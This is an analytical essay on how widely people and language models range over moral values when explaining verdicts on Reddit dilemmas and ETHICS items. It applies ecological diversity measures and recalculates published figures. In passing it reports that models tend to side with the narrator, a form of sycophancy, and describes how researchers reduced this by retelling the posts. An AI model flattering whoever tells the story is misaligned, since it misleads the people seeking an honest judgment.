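Russo and colleagues publish percentages based on people's and models' rationales for real dilemmas, but no effective numbers for all the dilemmas combined. The percentages narrow the range in which those numbers could fall, and the figures below are new calculations from the percentages.

For people, the ten most common values account for 5.5, 4.5, 4.2, 3.9, 3.8, 3.5, 3.3, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.1% of mentions. For models, the shares are 22.3, 12.7, 10.9, 7.8, 6.6, 5.9, 4.7, 3.9, 3.6 and 3.2%. The other 50 values make up the remaining 64.8% of people's mentions and 18.4% of models' mentions, in unknown proportions.

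Entropy is highest if the remaining mentions are spread evenly over the 50 values outside the top ten, which gives each value 1.296% of mentions for people and 0.368% for models. It is lowest if the remaining mentions are concentrated in as few values as possible. None of these values can have a larger share than the tenth most common value, or it would be in the top ten. For people, the narrowest arrangement is therefore 30 values at 2.1%, one at 1.8% and 19 unused. For models, it is five values at 3.2%, one at 2.4% and 44 unused. The true entropies must lie between these extremes.

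| Measure, all dilemmas together | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ten share | 35.2% | 81.6% |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 3.67 to 3.98 | 2.52 to 2.91 |
| Normalised entropy ($K = 60$) | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| Effective number of values | 39 to 53 | 12 to 18 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 37 to 46 | about 10 |

The ranges for people and models do not overlap on any measure. By the effective number, people range over values between 2.1 and 4.3 times as widely as the models do. The inverse Simpson index gives a ratio of 3.6 to 4.7. The models' index can be narrowed to about 10 because their most common values make up so much of the sum of squared shares that the distribution of the other 50 values barely affects it. Autonomy alone contributes about half of the sum.

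Richness is the only order on which people and models could score the same, since both may have mentioned all 60 values at least once. The taxonomy's exact length is uncertain, but this makes little difference. With 64 values instead of 60, the upper limits would rise from 53 to 56 for people and from 18 to 19 for models, and the lower limits would stay the same.

### Range within a dilemma and between dilemmas

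Russo and colleagues also calculated normalised entropy for each dilemma separately. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. They do not state what they divided the entropy by. If it was $\ln 60$, these averages correspond to about 10.3 effective values for people ($60^{0.57}$) and 6.6 for models ($60^{0.46}$). If it was the logarithm of the number of values that came up in each dilemma, the averages measure evenness, and converting them to effective values would require those numbers.

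On this assumption, people's range is about 1.6 times as wide as the models' within a typical dilemma, and at least 2.1 times as wide across all dilemmas together. The extra difference must come from how much the mix of values changes from one dilemma to the next.

A model might cite autonomy and care equally often, both about the brother's tuition and about a neighbour's loud music. A group of people might cite autonomy and care equally often about the tuition, but privacy and justice equally often about the music. The model and the group each have an effective number of 2 within each dilemma. Over the two dilemmas together, the model still has 2 and the group has 4.

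Ecologists call the diversity within a typical habitat alpha, the diversity between habitats beta and the diversity of everything pooled gamma. Jost shows that, for entropy, the within and between parts add up to the pooled total. Once they have become effective numbers, they multiply:

$$D_{\text{within}} \times D_{\text{between}} = D_{\text{pooled}}$$

The between-case number is 1 if every dilemma has the same mix of values. It equals the number of dilemmas if all dilemmas have equal weight and no value appears in more than one of them. In the example, it is 1 for the model and 2 for the group.

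Jost warns that researchers should average the entropies before converting to an effective number. Converting first can make within-habitat diversity greater than pooled diversity, which makes no sense. He also advises against comparing raw entropies as ratios. Two habitats on different continents, each with 50 equally common bird species and none in common, have a within-to-pooled entropy ratio of 0.85, which makes them look nearly identical. The ratio of effective numbers is 0.5, the lowest possible for two equal habitats. Values are affected in the same way. An entropy of 0.46 is 81% of an entropy of 0.57, but the corresponding 6.6 effective values are only 64% of 10.3.

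Dividing the pooled figures by the figures within a dilemma gives a between-case number of 3.8 to 5.2 for people and 1.9 to 2.8 for models. On a logarithmic scale, where the within-dilemma and between-dilemma parts add up to the pooled gap, the between-dilemma part accounts for 40% to 69% of it. This suggests that much of the gap comes from models reusing the same values across dilemmas, while people bring up different values when the situation changes. Measuring only single dilemmas would miss this.

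These are also new calculations, and they depend on how the dilemmas are weighted as well as on the divisor. The multiplication rule is exact only if each dilemma has the same weight in the average as in the pooled percentages. Russo and colleagues appear to have averaged over dilemmas, but in the pooled percentages a dilemma with more mentions counts for more.

Researchers can choose what counts as a case. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) treated each of 15 language models as a case and took 50 responses from each model for every combination of topic and prompt. Its within-case diversity is the average diversity of one model's responses, and its between-case diversity measures how much the models differ from one another. The same approach could show whether ten models together cover more values than any one of them, which a split by dilemma cannot. *How to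 partition diversity* (2014) gives each subcommunity its own alpha, beta and gamma. Researchers could use these figures to find dilemmas in which people cite values they rarely cite elsewhere.

### Unequal numbers of mentions

Larger samples turn up more values. Chao and colleagues stress that sample size affects every Hill number, not only richness, although the effect is weaker at higher orders. Russo and colleagues matched the number of replies from people and models, but that does not make the number of value mentions equal, because a model's rationale may name three values where a person's one-line comment names one. Pooling the rationales of ten models multiplies the mentions again.

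Rarefaction corrects for this by calculating how many values the larger sample would probably have contained if it had been as small as the other one. If a sample has $n$ mentions, $S$ different values and $X_i$ mentions of value $i$, the expected number of values in a random subsample of $m$ mentions is

$$S(m) = S - \sum_i \frac{\binom{n-X_i}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

Each fraction is the probability that the subsample misses value $i$. In the tuition example, the ten mentions cover four values. Suppose a model has produced five mentions covering three values. A random five of the ten would miss autonomy 2% of the time, parental responsibility 8%, justice 22% and harmony 50%. These probabilities add up to 0.83, so the expected number of values in the subsample is $4 - 0.83$, or about 3.2. The fair comparison is therefore 3.2 against 3, which removes most of the apparent difference.

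For the inverse Simpson index, Chao and colleagues give an even simpler formula:

$${}^2D(m) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This formula matters for comparing dilemmas because each dilemma has about 32 human judgments. Suppose that each judgment contains one value and that people draw on the same mix of values in every dilemma. Their pooled index of 37 to 46 would still fall to between 17 and 19 within a dilemma, because 32 mentions cannot show the whole range. The models' index would fall only from about 10 to about 8. Small samples alone would therefore reduce a roughly fourfold gap to a little over twofold and make people's values appear to change between dilemmas when they did not.

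Sample size may therefore explain some of the models' apparent reuse, but probably not all of it. The effective number based on entropy is never lower than the inverse Simpson index for the same mentions, so sampling alone should leave people with at least 17 effective values per dilemma, whereas the reported average corresponds to about 10. With three mentions per rationale, the sampling effect would be even weaker, and people's index would fall only to between 27 and 31. Russo and colleagues could measure the effect directly by randomly shuffling the rationales among the dilemmas and recalculating. Any between-case diversity that remained after shuffling would be an artefact.

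Equal sample sizes also tend to flatter the narrower speaker, because a small sample captures most of a narrow range and misses much of a wide one. Chao and colleagues therefore offer a second way to standardise, by coverage: the share of all the mentions a speaker would ever make that belong to values already in the sample. Researchers can estimate coverage from $f_1$, the number of values with exactly one mention, and $f_2$, the number with exactly two:

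$$C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}\cdot\frac{(n-1)f_1}{(n-1)f_1 + 2f_2}$$

In the tuition comments, harmony is the only value mentioned once and justice the only one mentioned twice, so the estimated coverage is 92%. If many values were mentioned only once, that would suggest the sample had missed many others. Researchers can use these estimates to compare people and models at the same coverage, even if people need more mentions to reach it.

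Mentions of values in the same rationale are also not independent. Someone who writes about compassion is probably more likely to mention care in the next sentence. Ecologists who empty insect traps have a similar problem, and Chao and colleagues treat the trap as the unit, recording only whether each species is present in it. The natural unit for moral values is the rationale. When rarefying, researchers would draw whole rationales at random and count each value once per rationale, however often the writer repeats it.

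### Values that overlap

All of the measures so far treat any two values as completely different. On the list of 60, care is as far from nurturing as it is from punctuality. Leinster and Cobbold's similarity-sensitive diversity removes this assumption. It needs a similarity $Z_{ij}$ for each pair of values, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For each value, the formula first adds up the share of mentions that go to it or to something like it:

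$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

This sum replaces the plain share inside the Hill number:

$${}^qD^Z = \left(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At $q=1$ it becomes $\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln (Zp)_i\right)$. If no two values have anything in common, the result is the ordinary Hill number.

Commenters who divide their mentions equally among care, compassion and nurturing have an ordinary effective number of 3, the same as commenters who divide theirs equally among care, justice and privacy. If each pair among care, compassion and nurturing has a similarity of 0.8, a figure invented for this example, then $(Zp)_i$ is $(1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3$, or 0.87, for each value, and the first group's effective number falls to 1/0.87, or 1.15. The second group's stays at 3 if the similarities among care, justice and privacy are 0. A model that always writes "care" has an effective number of 1, so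 the first group's number is 3 times the model's before similarity is counted and 1.15 times after.

The measure also makes the result less dependent on how finely a taxonomy divides values. Leinster and Cobbold describe three species with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%. Biologists then reclassify the largest as two species of equal size. If the species were honesty, autonomy and care, this would be like dividing care into care and compassion. The ordinary effective number rises from 2.5 to 3.7, although the responses have not changed. Taking account of similarity, with a value of 0.9 between the two halves, keeps the number at 2.5 after rounding.

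The published percentages allow a partial check. Counting care and compassion as one value would lower the models' effective number by about 12% and people's by about 6%, which would widen the gap. Near-synonyms outside the top ten, such as nurturing and thoughtfulness, can't be checked this way because Russo and colleagues do not report shares for them.

Accounting for similarity can reverse a diversity ranking. Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies in the canopy and the understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treated all species as unrelated, the canopy was at least as diverse at every order. When they set the similarity between species of the same genus at 0.5, the understorey was more diverse at orders above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. They admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but argue that leaving similarity out is also a choice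 and discards relevant information.

However, taking similarities into account can only lower the effective number or leave it unchanged. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the formula to places in AI-generated images, states this relation backwards.

Researchers could even measure diversity without a taxonomy. At $q=2$, similarity-sensitive diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly chosen individuals. Leinster and Cobbold recommend this version for microbes, which biologists often cannot sort into species. Russo and colleagues already have embeddings for their 3,783 value expressions, so they could measure the similarity of random pairs of mentions without clustering them. The result would depend on the embedding model, which might give two phrases a high similarity because they share a word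 such as "respect". People's ratings of how close two values are to being the same reason would be a better source, though covering 60 values completely would mean rating 1,770 pairs.

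## People and models explaining their verdicts on real dilemmas

The percentages so far come from one experiment, in which Russo and colleagues compared comments on a Reddit forum with the answers of ten language models. The people and the models read different versions of each dilemma and answered under different instructions. The comments also came from many people, while each model answered the same question repeatedly. These differences limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the percentages.

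### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues collected all the dilemmas posted to the "Am I the Asshole" forum between July and December 2024. The 22,451 posts drew 684,360 direct replies, or about 30 per post (the paper gives an average of 42, which does not match its totals). The researchers kept only the two most common of the forum's five standard verdicts, "Not the Asshole" and "You're the Asshole", which made up 98.6% of replies. They left out replies that blamed everyone, blamed no one or asked for more information.

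The researchers did not show the models the original posts, for two reasons. Models train on a great deal of Reddit text, so they might repeat threads they had memorised. They also tend to side with whoever is telling the story, a form of sycophancy. Russo and colleagues measured the gap between the models' and commenters' verdicts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was 0.12 where over 90% of commenters supported the narrator, and more than 0.35 where over 90% opposed the narrator.

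The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell every dilemma without the forum's phrases and framing. They then asked it three times whether each retelling still resembled a post from the forum, and discarded any that it flagged at least once. The 7.2% they kept make up the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. On the retellings, the two divergences were 0.12 and 0.14, so the rewriting seems to have removed most of the bias towards the narrator. But the dilemmas they kept are the ones that look least like ordinary posts, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

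To check that the retellings kept the posts' meaning, Russo and colleagues showed originals to 50 people and retellings to 50 others. Both groups answered multiple-choice questions about who the narrator was, what kind of issue was at stake, how many parties were involved and which action was in question. Between 86% and 92% of the people who read retellings chose the answer that was most common among those who read originals.

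This shows that the retellings preserved the gist, but a verdict can depend on a detail. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) describes a post from the same forum by someone whose sister has social anxiety. The sister asked the poster to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception, and the poster told her to do it herself. The top commenter condemned the poster solely because of what the sister needed to buy, which in the commenter's view made it a terrible time for a lesson in confidence. A retelling that mentioned only "an errand" could pass all four questions and still omit the commenter's reason.

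Some retellings also leave it unclear whose behaviour is being judged. In one published example, a 16-year-old cashier breaks a rule about receipts, and her older sister and supervisor files a disciplinary report. Either sister could have written the original post, and the models had to judge "the main actor". If commenters cleared the cashier and a model condemned the supervisor, they would agree about the case, but the study would record a disagreement. The question about the narrator's identity might not reveal the mix-up, because "sibling" is correct for both sisters.

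All five of the published examples are in the third person, whereas people on the forum tell their own stories. To test how much this matters, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had a model rewrite 2,939 posts from the forum in several ways and asked four other models to judge each version. Small edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the models' ordinary inconsistency, since they changed their verdicts on 4% to 13% of dilemmas when given the same text again. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%. The models had five verdicts to choose from, so the figure would probably be lower with two. Even so, part of the disagreement between people and models in the Moral Dilemma Dataset may come from the retelling.

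### How closely the models' verdicts matched people's

The ten models came from six families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral, DBRX and Qwen. Each model received a prompt to act as an impartial moral evaluator, decide whether the main actor's behaviour was acceptable, and then give a "concise explanation". Each model answered once for every human judgment.

For each dilemma, the researchers calculated the gap between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's answers with that verdict. If the shares were 60% and 90%, the gap would be 0.30. The table shows the average gaps at two temperatures.

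| Source of the answers | Average gap, temperature 0 | Average gap, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Personas from commenting history | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Personas from stated age and gender | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
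| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The personas were meant to make a model answer like a varied group of commenters. In one version, each prompt gave the model an age and a gender, drawn at random in the proportions that the forum's users had reported. In the other, the researchers estimated each commenter's age, gender and political leaning from the other forums where they posted, and gave the model those scores. Neither version matched people as well as the plain GPT models did, so demographic differences of this kind probably don't explain the gap. The council drew each answer from a randomly chosen model in the pool. It did better than any single model, but beat o1 by only one point.

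If the dilemmas are spread evenly within the published consensus levels, an average of 75% of commenters are on the majority side. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would then have an average gap of 0.25, as would a model that found the behaviour acceptable in exactly half of its answers to every dilemma. The GPT models do barely better than either. A gap of zero is not a realistic target, because two random groups of 32 people from the same community would differ by about 0.08 on average through chance alone. These are new calculations, and they rely on consensus levels that are oddly equal in size. Each of the five levels has 323 or 324 dilemmas, which is what a researcher would get by ranking all the dilemmas and cutting the list into fifths. Russo and colleagues describe the levels as having fixed widths and do not explain the equal counts.

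The averages hide a large difference between clear and contested dilemmas. The models matched commenters well when at least 90% of them agreed, but the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council when commenters split almost evenly. With a gap of 0.34, a model might split 89 to 11 where people split 55 to 45. The models therefore gave some indication that contested dilemmas were open to dispute, but much less than the commenters did.

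It is unclear whether the models were more lenient or harsher than people. In their July 2025 preprint, Russo and colleagues wrote that the models' dominant verdict on contested dilemmas was usually "Acceptable". The published version leaves this out. The two versions also differ on the human verdicts. According to the preprint, 63% of comments cleared the narrator and 27% condemned them, while the published version reverses the two figures. In both versions the figures add up to only 90%, although the researchers had removed all other verdicts.

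The preprint's order is more plausible for the forum as a whole. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that the top comment cleared the narrator in 76.4% of 10,826 earlier posts and condemned them in 17%. The 1,618 selected dilemmas could still differ from that pattern. Models that default to "Acceptable" are far more lenient than people if most commenters on these dilemmas condemned the narrator, but they match the majority if most commenters cleared the narrator.

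### The values in their rationales

Russo and colleagues sorted the values from all the rationales into their taxonomy, then compared how often people and models mentioned each one. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both.

| Value | Share of people's mentions | Share of models' mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| Compassion | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Respect | 4.2% | 7.8% |
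| Care | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| Harmony | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Honesty | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Integrity | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Justice | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Well-being | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| Freedom | 2.1% | at most 3.2% |
| Responsibility | at most 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Own top ten together | 35.2% | 81.6% |

Autonomy, care and well-being account for 45.9% of the models' mentions and 11.6% of people's. That gap is about three-quarters of the 46-point difference between the top-ten shares. For honesty, integrity and justice, the models' and people's shares are within 1.5 points of each other. The models' range is therefore narrower largely because they rely heavily on three rather general values.

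Russo and colleagues conclude that the models reflect the majority perspective in the community. The overlap between the models' ten most common values and people's supports this, but the order of the values fits it less well. Well-being is the models' third most common value, yet it accounts for about one in 45 of people's mentions. If the models only exaggerated the community's preferences, compassion would rank second for them, but it ranks fifth.

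Within individual dilemmas, people's normalised entropy was higher than the models' at every level of consensus, and the difference was largest for contested dilemmas. In the main dataset, the averages were 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. On a further 300 dilemmas from the same forum, which were not used to build the taxonomy, the averages were 0.55 and 0.47, a gap about a quarter smaller.

Part of the gap on contested dilemmas may arise because models' verdicts vary less than people's. If half of the commenters think the writer should pay for his brother's degree and half think he need not, their comments will contain reasons for both views. A model that nearly always says he need not pay will mostly give reasons for that view. It may be able to give as many reasons for each view as people do, but it seldom argues for the other one. Russo and colleagues could test this by comparing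 only rationales for the same verdict.

The same effect could inflate the figure for autonomy, because autonomy is a natural reason for saying that someone did nothing wrong. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) offers some support for this. It had pairs of models debate 1,000 dilemmas on which the forum's commenters had disagreed most. Before seeing any other model's answer, GPT-4.1 cleared the narrator in about 80% of cases, compared with 50% to 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 also appealed most to personal autonomy and to consent and personal boundaries. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence.

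### Which values the models underuse

Russo and colleagues also list the ten values that people used disproportionately more often than models. Inclusivity comes first, at 41.1%, followed by convenience (19.1%), communication (15.8%), protection (14.0%), prosperity (12.4%) and happiness (10.6%). Consideration, emotionality and self-care are all between 8% and 9%, and child welfare is last, at 7.2%.

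The paper describes each percentage as the difference between the human and model frequencies, divided by the model frequency. By that description, people mentioned inclusivity 41.1% more often than models did.

These figures cannot be based on the same shares as the top-ten table. Values outside the top ten account for 64.8% of people's mentions but only 18.4% of the models', so a typical value in this group should be about 250% more common among people, but the largest difference on the list is 41.1%. The figures also cannot be differences in percentage points, because no value outside people's top ten can have more than 2.1% of their mentions.

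The researchers may have compared raw counts. If so, the figures fit together only if the models made at least 2.5 times as many mentions of values as people did. That could be because the counts combined ten models, because each model's rationale named more values, or both. Using raw counts would change every ratio by the same factor, so the order of the list would still be correct. The list is therefore better evidence of which values the models neglect than of how much they neglect them.

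Russo and colleagues say that the values more typical of people reflect sensitivity to relationships and emotions. This describes inclusivity, communication and emotionality, but not convenience and prosperity, which are second and fifth on the list. These two values suggest that people are also more inclined than models to cite practical considerations, such as the trouble or expense a request would cause.

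The human data in these comparisons come from one English-speaking forum. Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that Reddit users are mostly young and tend to be male, educated and liberal or libertarian. The values at stake also vary between forums. In the dilemmas that Chen and colleagues collected from Reddit advice forums, security often conflicted with self-actualisation and growth when people asked about careers. On the friendship forum and the forums for asking men or women, security more often conflicted with respect, connection or commitment. People elsewhere might use a different or narrower mix of values.

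### A crowd against one model

The main objection to the study is that it compares a crowd with one model, so it cannot show that a single person ranges more widely over values than a model does. A crowd's range includes the differences between its members, while one model's repeated answers differ very little. van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 dilemmas to four models 15 times each, at a temperature of 0.4, and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts. It averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1 would score 0.043 if it gave the same verdict all 15 times on 72% of the dilemmas and deviated once on each of the rest. A crowd split evenly between two of the five verdicts would score 0.43. Russo and colleagues used a higher temperature, and reasons can vary where verdicts do not, but sampling a model again is still clearly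 a poor substitute for asking another person.

A fairer test would give the same people the same dilemmas several times, far enough apart for them to forget their answers. None of the studies of Reddit rationales has done this.

Comparing one human comment with one model answer is easier, and *Normative Evaluation* comes close to this. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave the original posts to seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, and asked for a verdict with a one-paragraph explanation. They then used trained classifiers to detect six moral themes (fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, relational obligation and social norms) in the explanations and in the top comment on each post. The models tended to invoke fairness more often and feelings less often than the commenters did. They generally used each theme about as often as it occurred in the dilemmas.

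These results show a difference in emphasis, but six themes are too few to reveal much about range. The top comment is also unusual because other users voted it to the top. The classifiers were trained to find themes in dilemmas, so they may make more mistakes on explanations. The researchers checked roughly 100 predictions by eye and found them good enough for a secondary analysis.

The objection is weaker for the top-ten shares, which appear to combine the rationales of all ten models. If each model had its own favourite values, combining them would have spread the mentions over more values, but 81.6% still fell on ten, so the models were narrow as a group too. The comparison is still unequal, because the same ten models answered all 1,618 dilemmas while the commenters changed from one post to the next. An equal comparison would need ten people who each answered every dilemma.

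Other evidence suggests that different models tend to give similar reasons even when they disagree about the verdict. On the post about the sister with social anxiety, the seven models reached four different verdicts. Most still described the same tension, between supporting the sister and encouraging her to grow, and favored one side or the other. The top comment based its verdict on the nature of the purchase, which none of the models did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post partly because the verdicts differed so much, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.

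In their later study of debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared explanations more systematically. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose up to five values from a list of 48 for each explanation, then compared pairs of explanations using the Jaccard index, which is the number of values two sets share divided by the number of distinct values across both. When two models agreed on a verdict, their explanations scored between 0.4 and 0.5, which corresponds to about three shared values out of five. When they disagreed, the overlap was significantly smaller.

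The labelling was not very consistent. When Gemini labelled the same explanations again with different settings, the similarity between its two sets of values was only 0.64. Its labels had a similarity of 0.53 with a human judge's and 0.55 with GPT-5's. The measured values of two models that agree on a verdict are therefore almost as similar as two readers' labels for the same text. Much of the remaining difference between such models could be labelling error, although the differences in emphasis between GPT-4.1 and the others were statistically significant. The study labelled no human comments, so it can't show whether people who agree on a verdict share fewer values than models do.

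### Instructions, style and length

The models in the Reddit study were instructed to answer concisely as impartial evaluators, while commenters had no such instructions. Commenters were writing in public to a stranger, often after seeing other people's comments, and could win votes. Someone who sees that 20 people have already written "it's your money" may look for a new reason, which would widen the crowd's range, or give the same one, which would narrow it. The models never saw one another's answers, so they couldn't react in either way.

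A model's instructions can change its verdict substantially. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the dilemma, with no request for a judgment, and another model classified their answers, 55% of verdicts changed. The share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many answers offered support and practical advice without blaming anyone. Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel do not tell it to act as an impartial evaluator, so they may see different reasons from those Russo and colleagues collected.

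Instructions can also change the values directly. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the debating models to emphasise empathy and understanding, all three used that value 20% to 40% more. The word "impartial" might similarly discourage a model from appealing to loyalty or family. Russo and colleagues left this word out of their persona prompts. Comparing the values under the two kinds of prompt would help to show whether the word matters, but they report only the verdicts for the personas.

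The rationales also differ in wording. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured how much distinctive vocabulary two explanations of the same dilemma shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of models scored between 0.25 and 0.40, while a model paired with the top comment scored only 0.13 to 0.15, so models write more like one another than like forum users. Sachdeva and van Nuenen report no score for pairs of commenters, so their results don't show whether wording varies more among forum users than among models.

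The length of the rationales could also matter, but Russo and colleagues do not report how many values the average model rationale or human comment contained. If each model rationale contained three different values, autonomy would appear in about two-thirds of them. If each human comment contained only one, autonomy would appear in about one comment in 18. A single model rationale would then cover more values than a single human comment, even though the models repeated the same values far more often. Russo and colleagues could check this with their existing data.

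### Newer models

Russo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, whose makers have since released much stronger ones. No study appears to have repeated the comparison of rationales with models from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared people with 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 307 dilemmas came from film plots and from situations that AI agents might face. People and models first chose between two courses of action, then chose again with two added options, a compromise and one that changed the terms of the conflict.

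Another model labelled the values behind each choice, using a list of 16. On the film dilemmas, the extra options moved both people and models towards wisdom, by 5.8 percentage points for people and 8.4 for GPT-5. Freedom fell by 4.4 to 7.5 points for the seven models with published figures, but by only 0.8 for people. The newer models therefore do not favour freedom over everything else when a compromise is available. However, these figures measure the values behind choices, and a model that chooses a compromise might still explain it by appealing to autonomy.

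Choi and colleagues also found that models, unlike people, chose the extra options much more often when GPT-5 had written them. Human volunteers wrote the extra options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. People chose the extra options about equally often in both sets (60.4% and 62.2%), while the models chose the human-written ones 41.0% of the time and GPT-5's 82.0% of the time. The two sets contained different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the cause. If it is, a similar preference could have affected the Reddit study, where the models judged dilemmas that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten and the commenters judged posts by other people.

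## People and models choosing reasons from the same list

In the Reddit study, Russo and colleagues found that models concentrated on far fewer values than people did, but they relied on software to find those values in texts that differed in style and length. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people and models the same list of reasons and asking them to mark the ones that apply. Writing style and length then don't affect the count, and researchers don't need software that could miss values or add ones that aren't there.

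A fixed list has drawbacks too. People and models can choose only the reasons on it, so the comparison may leave out considerations such as convenience, which Reddit users cite more readily than models do. Seeing the list may also lead people and models to choose reasons they would not have come up with on their own. If models can use many values but usually write about the same few, a list may hide this.

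Few researchers have compared the reasons people and models choose from the same list. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most evaluations test whether models match human judgments. Kumar and Jurgens (2025) used a shared list in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, asking speakers of six languages to rate how far four ethical principles and eight other factors had influenced their choices. But they asked models only to predict those people's answers, so the results don't show what reasons models would give for their own choices.

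### Ten principles and seven models

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for their own verdicts and reasons on 500 short items from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. They used 100 items from each of its five parts: everyday wrongdoing, duties and excuses, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models from the Gemma family. The researchers call the first three frontier models, although their makers have since released stronger ones.

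Anyone who judged an everyday action to be wrong marked one or more of ten principles as the reason:

- avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises
- justice, making amends and doing good to others
- gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respectfulness.

The researchers adapted these principles from two philosophers, W. D. Ross and Robert Audi. Ross held that there are several basic duties, each of which can give way to a weightier one, so a person may break a promise to prevent serious harm. For the items about excuses, annotators and models first labeled how the excuse related to the duty and could then mark principles from the same list. For the justice items, they chose a single reason, such as that the person deserved the treatment. The utilitarianism and virtue items had only free-text reasons, which Machidon and colleagues did not sort into categories.

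### Agreement on verdicts and on principles

The frontier models matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88.1%. Judging by verdicts alone, these models look much like people.

Machidon and colleagues compared the principles using the Jaccard index, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen used to measure overlap between pairs of explanations. The index ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Suppose a person marks harm and promise-keeping, and a model marks harm and respectfulness. They share one principle out of three, so their overlap is 0.33. The index also falls when one judge marks more principles than the other. If the person marks only harm and the model marks harm, respectfulness and justice, the overlap is again 0.33, even though the model included the person's only reason. Machidon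 and colleagues do not report how many principles people and models marked on average, so a difference in number may account for some of the low scores.

The table shows average overlap for the principles and the proportion of identical choices where judges could pick only one option.

| What they chose | Two people | Two frontier models | Two open models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
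| Principles, everyday wrongdoing (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, excuses (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| How the excuse relates to the duty | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Reason about justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

On everyday wrongdoing, the overlap between people and models was only 0.350, but the overlap among people was only 0.420. Most of the mismatch between a person and a model would therefore also be found between two people. The 0.350 figure covers all seven models, so the frontier models alone may overlap more with people.

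The frontier models resembled one another far more, with an overlap of 0.687, even though they came from three different companies. The open models overlapped less, although they all belong to one family. This comparison uses several people and several models on the same items, which partly avoids a weakness of the Reddit study, where a crowd was compared with repeated answers from the same models.

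Some of the difference may still come from carelessness. A tired annotator might mark harm one day and respectfulness the next, and Machidon and colleagues had no one judge the same items twice. But the five annotators share a broadly Central European background, and a more varied group would probably have overlapped less. Kumar and Jurgens found, for example, that Spanish speakers gave more weight to the good of the majority and Russian speakers gave more to following rules.

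### From promises to respect and harm

People and models cited the principles at different rates. On everyday wrongdoing, respectfulness made up 25.7% of the frontier models' mentions and 18.4% of people's, while people cited promise-keeping and truthfulness more often than the models did. On excuses, people cited promise-keeping most, at 26.9% of mentions. The models cited it much less and cited harm, respectfulness and justice more. For example, a model might call it disrespectful to cancel on a friend at the last minute, while a person might say that it breaks a promise.

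All the annotators and models rejected the excuse in one item, but not all for the same reason. Someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." Two of the three annotators marked the excuse as irrelevant, presumably because a thief owes the toll like any other driver. Every model marked it as morally wrong.

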